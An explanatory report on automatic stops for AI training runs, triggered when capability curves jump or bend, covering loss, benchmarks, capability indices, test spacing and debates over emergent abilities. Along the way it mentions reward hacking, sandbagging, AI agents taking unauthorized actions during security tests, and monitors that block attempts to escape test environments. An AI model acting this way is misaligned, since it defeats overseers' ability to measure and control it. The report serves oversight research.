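# Automatic Stops for AI Training Runs When Capability Curves Jump or Bend

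## What an automatic stop is and where the idea came from

An automatic stop is a rule that halts the training of an AI model when a preset signal appears, without waiting for a person to decide. Some people propose basing the signal on the model's abilities. Software would test the model at intervals during training, plot its scores, and halt the run if they jumped, began to climb much faster than before, or suggested that the finished model would be far more capable than any in existence. The rule is meant to guard against overshoot, in which a developer starts a run expecting a modest improvement and ends it with a system far more capable than anything it has tested or prepared for.

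### What happens during a training run

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, learns in stages. During pretraining, a program feeds the model large amounts of text and code and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. During reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes "reward hacking", in which a model learns to collect the reward in a way its trainers never intended, such as cheating on an assessment.

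Developers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Better algorithms and data get more out of each operation, so researchers also use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for those gains.

The sign of progress that takes the least compute to measure is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text or code that the developer kept out of training. A lower loss means better predictions, but it does not show whether the model can now write a working program or break into a computer. Developers need benchmarks for that, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks. The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point in training. Developers can run benchmarks on a checkpoint or resume a halted run from one.

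### Jumps, kinks and nonlinearity

Suppose a developer tests a checkpoint each time the run's compute doubles, and records the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly. Four invented runs might look like this:

| Shape of the curve | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
| Jump | 20 | 22 | 24 | 36 | 38 | 40 |
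| Kink | 20 | 22 | 24 | 29 | 34 | 39 |
| Smooth nonlinearity | 20 | 21 | 23 | 26 | 30 | 35 |

A jump is a sudden change in the level of a curve. In the table, the score rises by 12 points between tests 3 and 4, instead of the 2 expected from the trend, and then returns to its earlier pace. A kink is a sudden change in slope with no break in level. In the table's example, the gain per test goes from 2 points to 5 and stays there, a slope ratio of 2.5. Nonlinearity is any departure from a straight line. In the last row, each gain is one point larger than the one before, so the curve bends upward throughout, with no sudden change at any single test.

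A score of 29 on test 4 could mean either a kink or a small jump. On test 5, a score of 34 would mean a kink, while 31 would mean a jump of three points followed by the old pace, but on this schedule the run has to double in size before that test. Whether a curve bends also depends on the graph's horizontal axis. The steady run makes a straight line only because each step along the axis doubles the compute, and the same scores would flatten out if plotted against the raw number of operations. A stop rule has to fix its axis before the run begins, because otherwise the people applying it could make a bend appear or disappear by redrawing the graph.

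### Curves within a run and curves across models

All four rows describe a single model at successive checkpoints. In most published capability curves, each point is a different finished model, plotted by release date. Outsiders can test released models, but companies usually keep checkpoint scores internal.

An automatic stop has to act on the curve within a run, because a jump from one released model to the next becomes visible only after the newer model's training has ended. The curve within a run and the curve across released models can't replace each other. If the best existing model scores 30 and a new run climbs smoothly from 20 to 60, the developer has overshot even though the curve within the run has no break. If a run leaps from 5 to 15 while the best existing model scores 60, the curve within the run does break, but the jump is probably harmless.

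### From the improvements counter to Hillebrandt's proposal

The idea long predates today's language models. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagined a primitive program that improves its own code and proposed giving it an "improvements counter". If the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, the counter should alert the programmers, save the program and shut it down if it makes 50,000 within 24 hours. The check would run after every improvement, because a lot can happen between hourly checks. Yudkowsky then proposed a softer, staged response, which would give an early notice at 10,000 unreviewed improvements, stop self-improvement at 50,000, and shut the program down fully at 51,000.

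Yudkowsky conceded that any given alert would almost certainly be a false alarm, but he still thought the counter was worth having because programmers ought to be present for a steep climb, even if it soon levels off. The counter would also miss a takeoff that showed up only in the quality of the improvements. Current proposals track test scores, whereas the counter tracked changes that a program makes to itself, but both start from a normal rate of progress and trigger a response when progress reaches some multiple of that rate, even if nobody is awake.

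The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a similar but broader idea, the tripwire. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, developers would test a system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crossed some boundary in behaviour, ability or content.

Hauke Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, brought the idea to modern training runs in a short post of 4 August 2023. The argument starts from an asymmetry. A developer can measure compute exactly, but the gain from a better algorithm or dataset is much harder to foresee, so running a new recipe at full scale is a gamble on how good the result will be. The proposal then goes as follows:

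1. A developer with a new algorithm or dataset first trains with far less compute than the last frontier model (the most capable one so far) used, then pauses to see how the new model compares.
2. It tests real abilities as well as loss. Hillebrandt lists general benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, and tests for deception, hacking, power-seeking and other dangerous traits. At the time some developers tracked loss during training, but few seemed to test abilities.
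3. It tests more often as the run nears the performance of the last frontier model. Hillebrandt suggests shortening the intervals exponentially after 10^22 FLOP.
4. Software checks whether an apparent break is statistically significant, at a level chosen in advance and with a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, a hundred independent checks of a perfectly steady curve at the 5 percent level would turn up about five breaks by chance.
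5. Training stops by itself if the software finds a discontinuity, kink or nonlinearity, or if early tests suggest that the finished model will land far past the frontier.

The trigger is loosely worded. Hillebrandt uses "kinky" to mean discontinuous, which is a jump in the terms above. A stop on any nonlinearity would halt many ordinary runs, because a benchmark score cannot pass 100 percent and every rising curve must bend as it nears that limit. A usable rule needs a direction and a minimum size. Choosing the direction also takes some thought, because Hillebrandt notes that a kink might be a sign of sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability.

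The post also leaves open who restarts a halted run and on what evidence. A shorter version by Hillebrandt, in *Hauke Hillebrandt's Shortform*, triggers the stop earlier. The run stops well before its predicted scores reach those of the previous frontier model, or when it seems on track to match them, so that people can examine the trajectory. This makes sense as a compulsory inspection after which the run may continue, since a permanent halt would forbid all progress. Hillebrandt wanted governments to enforce the tests and, ideally, regulators to perform them, with free software that would warn anyone training a model and would also run on cloud providers' servers.

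In a part of the proposal that is now outdated, Hillebrandt said that nobody should ever train past 10^26 FLOP, the point at which, on the scaling trends of 2023, a model's scores on the benchmark BIG-bench might exceed those of the best humans. California now uses the same figure as a threshold for regulation. TensorFeed reports that the state's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, applies to developers whose models take more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that its duties include publishing a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. These duties presuppose that companies will exceed Hillebrandt's limit.

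Hillebrandt's numbers show why a fixed ceiling on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months, a model that took 10^26 FLOP in August 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 in August 2026, after four halvings. Limits on the scale of training still have advocates. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to impose them.

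### Early stopping, thresholds and pauses

Engineers already halt training runs automatically for reasons unrelated to danger. Early stopping saves compute and guards against overfitting, in which a model starts to memorise its training data and gets worse on other data. Together AI, a company that trains models for customers, gives an example in its documentation. A job has a budget of 120 steps and tests the loss every 12. The best result comes at step 48. The tests at steps 60 and 72 show no improvement, so the run halts, the step-48 checkpoint becomes the final model, and the customer gets a refund for the unused steps. An automatic stop of Hillebrandt's kind instead halts a run because the model is improving too much.

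Valohai's *Early stopping*, a guide to a commercial training platform, shows engineers how to end a run as soon as accuracy exceeds 0.95. This saves money once the model is good enough, but the same setting could already enforce a safety limit. That limit would be crude, because the setting compares a single number with a fixed value and ignores how the number has been changing.

Most safety policies also work with fixed values. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or a halt. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if necessary. One of the paper's six candidates for X is the ability to advise a nonexpert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical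 or biological weapon. A stop on a jump or kink depends instead on how the model's ability is changing. A model can reach a threshold gradually, with no break in its capability curve, or triple its rate of improvement while still far below every threshold.

People usually decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even while it is still in development. A committee of company leaders recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. Anthropic's original policy went further and implied a temporary pause in training if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment in 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Coordinated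 Pausing* extends the threshold idea to several developers, who would all pause if a model failed a set of dangerous-capability tests.

One published threshold does refer to a rate. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* argues that a lab without protective measures in place should pause once its AI could triple the pace of the lab's software progress. However, this threshold concerns the speed of a company's research, and a single training run could reach it without a jump or bend in its capability curve.

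### The case for watching the rate of change

A threshold protects only against abilities that somebody has thought of and knows how to test. Karnofsky's list covers four areas of risk (chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and autonomy) and mostly includes things that some humans can already do. Karnofsky also says that most current evaluations are much easier than the tasks that would make a model catastrophically dangerous. A model could develop an ability outside those areas when there is no test for it, and Hillebrandt stresses that abilities often emerge suddenly and that developers cannot reliably predict them. A rule about the rate of change does not require anyone to name the ability. If general scores climb abnormally fast, something about the model has changed, and a halt gives people time to find out what changed.

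This is a good argument, but it assumes that the unforeseen ability affects scores on existing tests. If a model becomes good at one untested thing and nothing else, the curves stay smooth. Poor tests also delay detection. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model a testing programme and warn that evaluators will detect threshold crossings later and later unless the calibration of tests improves as AI systems become more capable.

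Other signals may reveal a change in the model earlier than benchmark scores do. *Early warning signals for capabilities during training* gives the example of a legal assistant that absorbs racial bias from old court opinions long before any benchmark shows it. The post suggests tracking the loss on many individual examples. When those losses begin to rise and fall together, the model may be forming a new skill that the examples share, possibly before the loss itself drops. The post also cautions that some abrupt transitions give no advance warning even in principle, and that almost nobody has worked on detecting abrupt transitions early in neural networks.

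### Whether any developer does this

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026 after AI agents took unauthorized actions during security tests. Both have since added halts that respond to a model's actions and need no human decision. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes OpenAI jobs that stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Nolan reports that Anthropic has a system that scans a model's actions, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a human.

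It is not always clear how automatic these systems are. Nolan describes an OpenAI monitor that triggers a pause if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes. But OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that staff "are expected to pause the activity" if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This account leaves the decision with people, and it is better evidence of OpenAI's procedure than Nolan's description.

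Capability played a part in OpenAI's slowdown. The same post cites preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. But that threshold was a fixed level, and managers chose to act on it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company also required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use or from staff use to release. That review happens between stages, whereas Hillebrandt's rule would apply during one.

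Neither company is known to use an automatic stop triggered by a jump or bend in a capability curve. This is weak evidence that no such stop exists, because developers publish little about the software that runs their training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or another developer could adopt one without outsiders hearing of it.

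## What is measured during training, and how often

An automatic stop needs a number that software can compute while the model is still in training. Developers already compute the loss throughout pretraining. They could also run a benchmark on each checkpoint, or combine many benchmarks into a capability index, a single score that adjusts for each test's difficulty. Benchmarks and indices are more informative than the loss about what the finished model will be able to do, but they take more compute and their scores are noisier.

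### Loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short fragments of words or code. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure the loss, the developer runs the model over text that it never saw in training, and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually followed. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

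where p₁ is the model's probability for the first token, p₂ its probability for the second, and so on. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.15. The model was about as uncertain as if it had faced a choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens each time.

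In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's base models (models that have finished pretraining but not yet gone through reinforcement learning) on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. Small differences matter on this scale. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They estimated that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, when it began to fall much faster.

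A large sample of text can resolve differences of that size. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.0015. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real error is larger. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts this. Sampling error matters less within a single run, because every checkpoint is tested on the same text, and a passage that is unusually hard for one checkpoint will usually be hard for the next.

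Checking a model during training takes little compute. Predicting a token takes roughly a third of the arithmetic of training on it, so a check on ten million tokens uses about one three-millionth of the compute of a run that trains on ten trillion. Three thousand such checks would add a tenth of a percent to the run's compute.

A loss curve can bend for reasons unrelated to a dangerous gain in ability. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues found in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* that a language model's loss falls quickly at first, then abruptly slows down early in training. With both axes logarithmic, the curve forms two nearly straight lines. A stop rule that takes its baseline from before the slowdown will predict too much improvement and may miss a real acceleration later.

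Other changes come late in the run, when developers adjust the training itself. They usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and the loss falls as the parameters settle. Many also change the mix of data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes final phases with extra mathematics, code or instructions. If the held-out text is code and the share of code in training goes up, the loss on that text will probably drop faster. Developers plan these changes in advance, so a rule can allow for them by comparing the run with an earlier one on the same schedule, if one exists.

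### What the loss leaves out

Pachocki wants perplexity to become a shared measure for the industry, but lists four problems with it. Developers test on different datasets and train on different mixtures of data, so their numbers can't be compared. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, especially the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Finally, nobody knows how low it can go.

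The first problem is that different companies' published losses cannot be compared directly. GPT-4 has a loss of about 0.91, and Anthropic's Claude 1, also from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313. This does not make Claude 1 the better model, because each company used its own text and units. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Even on a single dataset, old and new models may not be comparable. OpenAI reports its loss on code, which Pachocki concedes is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on.

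Loss per token can mislead when models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. This difficulty is not on Pachocki's list. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text. The first splits the text into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.8 per token. The second splits it into 200 longer tokens and has a loss of 1.0 per token. The total loss is 200 for both, so they predict the text equally well, but the first seems better because its loss per token is lower. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, and by ln 2 to convert it to bits, gives 0.29 bits per byte for both.

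PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, considers the labs' scores not directly comparable, and thezvi quotes him suggesting that labs may need to report bits per byte. One exception is Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, whose score of 0.819 can be compared with OpenAI's because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test text. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have shifted its curve.

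These problems weaken one half of Hillebrandt's trigger, the forecast that the finished model will far surpass the frontier, when the frontier model belongs to another developer. They have little effect on the other half, a test for a jump or kink within one run, because the text and tokenizer stay the same.

Pachocki's second problem has a partial remedy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group of AI developers, suggests measuring perplexity on scientific, technical or other specialised text during training. If perplexity on virology papers fell sharply, testers would at least know which subject to examine, possibly before the model could answer any hard questions about viruses.

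The missing gains from reinforcement learning are more serious. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures, with scores from Anthropic's version of a capability index:

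| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The score rises by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A fixed limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is the more capable model. These comparisons are between finished models, but they also apply to a single run, where a stop rule needs a signal other than loss once pretraining ends.

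The loss can never reach zero because some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, and the lowest loss a model could reach is unknown. If this floor is 0.6 for a dataset, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the error that a model could still remove. If the floor is 0.3, the same fall removes a fifth. OpenAI's Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence near the floor. If he is right, a rule that waits for a drop of fixed size would become less sensitive as each drop came to matter more.

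A developer can also raise the measured loss without weakening the final product. 机器之心 lists some of the ways Kaplan describes, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. Any of these could happen innocently, but a company also loses almost nothing by making its pretraining loss look worse, because customers don't pay for a low one.

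### Scores on a single benchmark

To score a checkpoint on a benchmark, the developer needs a set of tasks, a prompt, sometimes tools such as a code editor, and a way to grade the answers. The score is usually a percentage.

Chance affects benchmark scores more than it affects the loss. If a model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 questions and a score near 50 percent, that is 3.5 percentage points, so two checkpoints of equal ability could easily differ by five points. Getting the standard error below one point at that score takes more than 2,500 questions, and few benchmarks of long, realistic tasks have close to that many.

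A score also reflects changes in ability only in the middle of its range. MMLU, the exam-style benchmark on Hillebrandt's list, has four options per question, so guessing earns 25 percent. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, GPT-3 43.9, GPT-4 86.4 and GPT-4.1 90.2. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without cheating. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent, and differences that small could be noise.

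Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a formula that corrects for both ends of the range:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing score) / (maximum score − guessing score)

with anything below zero counted as zero. On MMLU this turns GPT-2's 32.4 percent into 11 percent, and GPT-4's 86.4 into 90. The correction makes different tests easier to compare, but it can't separate two models that have both reached the ceiling. A long run may therefore outgrow several benchmarks. Its early checkpoints will be guessing on the hard tests and its late ones will get nearly everything right on the easy ones. Some developers, according to the Frontier Model Forum, are exploring partial credit for unfinished work on hard tasks, which would give a signal before a model can complete any of them.

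A high score can overstate a model's ability. METR's *Notes* report that roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Progress on one benchmark can also stay on trend while progress on others accelerates. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures but not on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools. WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, so the analysis could have missed a real bend. Still, a stop rule based only on WeirdML V2 might not have triggered when one based on mathematics problems did.

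### A capability index

A capability index tries to solve the problem of range by putting easy and hard tests on one scale. Most use item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that

probability correct = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability is exactly 50 percent.

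Take an easy question with a = 1 and b = 0, and a hard one with a = 2 and b = 2:

| Ability θ | Chance on the easy question | Chance on the hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 88% |
| 4 | 98% | 98% |

If a model improved by one unit at each checkpoint, its score on the hard question would jump from 12 to 50 percent, while its progress on the easy one would slow. The index would rise in a straight line, which makes it a better basis for detecting a break than either question alone, provided that the formula is roughly right.

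Software estimates θ, a and b by searching for the values that best fit the record of which models answered which questions correctly. A checkpoint that gets 88 percent of questions like the easy one and 50 percent of questions like the hard one has an ability of about 2. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so someone has to choose them. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI sets one question of medium difficulty to a = 1 and b = 0, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match its general Epoch Capabilities Index.

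Because the tests share a scale, any subset of them can yield a score, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the version of the index that Anthropic used to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. A developer could give early checkpoints a few easy questions and later ones a few hard questions, and plot all the scores on the same curve. It would have to fix the values of a and b before the run, since refitting the index with new data changes the scores of old checkpoints and could create or erase a bend in the curve.

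The method becomes unreliable when a model can answer nearly all of the hardest questions. If a checkpoint takes 100 questions of each kind in the table, it will get between three and four wrong on average at an ability of 4, about one at 5, and less than one for every three full tests at 6. A single ambiguous question or marking error could therefore shift the estimate by a full unit. Each question contributes a²p(1 − p) units of information, where p is the chance of a correct answer, and the standard error of θ is one over the square root of the total. With these 200 questions, the standard error is about 0.10 at an ability of 2 and 0.34 at an ability of 4. Adding more easy questions barely helps, because p(1 − p) is close to zero when a correct answer is nearly certain.

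Real scores have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval extends much further above the score than below it, as one would expect when too few tests are hard enough to show what the model can't do. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval's width of nearly seven points equals about half a year of progress at the frontier.

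METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. It became hard to estimate precisely in early 2026. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, when the hardest tasks in the suite took people about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to time tasks, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

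An automatic stop is supposed to limit how capable a model might be, so the upper end of the interval is the important one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* makes a similar point about safety policies, which it says rely partly on upper bounds on risk to justify releasing a model. It suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. That would raise the tests' ceiling, but such problems are poorly suited to measuring small, regular steps between checkpoints.

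An index uses one number to describe ability on every test, so a gain confined to one subject, such as designing pathogens, will barely change it. A developer should therefore run a few dangerous-capability tests separately. Index scores also depend on who computes them. Anthropic's version gives o3 a score of 149, just above Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of 145.3 to 148.5. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup but OpenAI's models in their public setup.

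### Testing an unfinished model

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining usually scores lower than it could after fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that teaches the model to follow instructions or perform a task. The checkpoint has learned to continue text, so it may answer a question with more questions, as though it were completing an exam paper. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may be uninformative before fine-tuning. Showing the model a few worked examples in the prompt recovers some of the missing ability.

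The high learning rate in mid-run also leaves a checkpoint's parameters unsettled, and the checkpoint has had none of the reinforcement learning that separates o3 from GPT-4o. Its raw score is therefore better read as a lower limit on what the finished model will do.

The most informative remedy is to copy the checkpoint, lower the learning rate on the copy, briefly apply fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and test the result. The original can continue training in the meantime. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers' policies, also expects testers to fine-tune a model and give it whatever tools and prompts produce its best performance. Each copy should get the same treatment, because a better fine-tuning recipe introduced halfway through the run would look like a jump in the model's abilities. Even then, the treatment may be too short to bring out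 abilities that full reinforcement learning would. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that methods for judging a final model from nearby checkpoints were not yet reliable, and that developers therefore made conservative estimates of how much abilities might change.

### How far apart the tests are

Early safety frameworks expressed the interval between tests as a multiple of effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's original policy, in September 2023, used a factor of four, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for a factor of six. METR's template also uses a factor of four, and adds a test at least every six months because new prompting and fine-tuning methods can improve a model after pretraining ends. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose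 AI, published in July 2025, instead asks developers to run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example by compute, time or stage of development.

Those multiples leave long gaps within a run. If each test comes at r times the compute of the one before, the last interval covers 1 − 1/r of the run's compute. The table assumes a 100-day run at constant speed with a test at the very end.

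| Compute multiple between tests | Share of the run in the last interval | Day of the last test before the end | Tests needed from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 75% | 25 | 7 |
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 14 |
| 1.25 | 20% | 80 | 42 |

If a model is tested only after each fourfold increase in effective compute, its capabilities could change sharply on day 26 and nobody would test it again for more than ten weeks. The gap can be even longer. METR's template measures the increase from the last model that the developer fully evaluated, so a run that ends at 3.9 times that model's effective compute would not trigger a test on the basis of compute. These intervals suit comparisons between successive models, but tests must be much closer together to catch a break within a run in time to stop it.

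Counting in effective compute makes the schedule harder to follow, because the developer has to estimate how much more efficient its new methods are. If they are three times as efficient, a fourfold rise in effective compute takes only a third more raw compute, and a developer that waited for a fourfold rise in raw FLOP would test far too late. Even a leading developer's raw totals can be modest. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less.

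Frequent testing takes less compute than the number of tests suggests, as long as the compute for each test grows with the run. Suppose fine-tuning and testing a copy of the model takes 2 percent of the compute spent up to that point, and that compute grows by a factor of r between tests. The early tests then take very little, and the total comes to 2 percent × r/(r − 1) of the full run's compute. That is 2.7 percent when r is 4 and 10 percent when r is 1.25. With a fixed set of benchmark questions, every test takes about the same compute, so 42 tests take about six times as much as 7.

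Time is a tighter constraint. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that mostly automated comparisons take days and deeper assessments of dangerous abilities take from a few days to a couple of weeks. On the 1.25 schedule, the gap after a checkpoint on day t is t/4 days, so a three-day test fits between checkpoints only from day 12 onward. A two-week assessment that begins on day 80 ends on day 94. Unless the developer pauses the run, the model will by then have had 17.5 percent more training than the copy being tested.

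A developer can avoid much of this by layering the tests. Software could check the loss continuously, compute a short index every day or two, and trigger a full assessment only when one of them departs from its expected path. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar approach, in which developers use light "leading indicators" to select models for closer study. It says some developers had begun to build live dashboards for these indicators, but the practice was not yet established in 2025. Anthropic's Kaplan also wants to keep loss as an early warning and add an index and targeted tests after training, according to 机器之心.

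Reinforcement learning needs its own testing schedule. If pretraining takes 80 percent of a run's compute, the reinforcement learning stage multiplies the total by only 1.25, so even the closest spacing in the table would test the model once before that stage and once after it. A gain like the one from GPT-4o to o3 could happen entirely between those two tests. Spacing the tests by reinforcement learning steps, for example after each twentieth of the stage, would avoid this. The training software already records how often the model earns its reward, but reward hacking can raise that figure without improving the model's ability. The developer therefore still has to test checkpoints on tasks not used in training.

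## Whether abilities really arrive in jumps

A stop triggered by a jump is useful only if some important abilities arrive in jumps and tests can detect the jumps. Researchers have argued about this since 2022. Most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models of different sizes, but several newer studies follow single runs from checkpoint to checkpoint.

### The claim that abilities emerge

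*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of scores against training compute, the curve for such an ability stays near random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it, so extending the flat part would not predict the climb.

The paper collects dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. On MMLU, models from three families scored no better than chance at about 10^22 FLOP, but far better at 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

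Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word is used in a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance. Its developers plausibly suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame and that scale alone would not be enough. But Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

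Wei and colleagues expected a model trained on better data to gain the same abilities with less compute, so they did not treat these scales as fixed. They also warned that some of the jumps might come from the way the tests were scored.

### Jumps made by scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that warning into a general explanation. Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If errors are independent, then

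chance of a fully correct answer ≈ p^L

Take a ten-token answer, and suppose that the model's error rate per token halves from each test to the next:

| Test | Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.975 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

The model improves at a constant rate, but its score on complete answers rises by 10 points, then 24, then 25, then 18. A stop rule based on that score could wrongly flag the rise between tests 2 and 3 as a kink, with a slope ratio of about 2.4. The rise comes later when answers are longer. For hundred-token answers, the chance of a perfect answer is only 8 percent at test 5, and the curve then follows nearly the same path as the ten-token curve did three tests earlier.

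Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores jumped as model size increased when they counted only perfect answers, but improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct.

They also showed that small tests can hide early progress. If a model gets each token right half the time, it will get a ten-token answer right about once in a thousand attempts. It would then have an 82 percent chance of scoring zero on a 200-question test. With more questions, every model in the GPT-3 family scored above chance. Gaps in size between models also make curves look steeper. The two largest models available to the researchers had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any gradual rise between those sizes would look like a single step.

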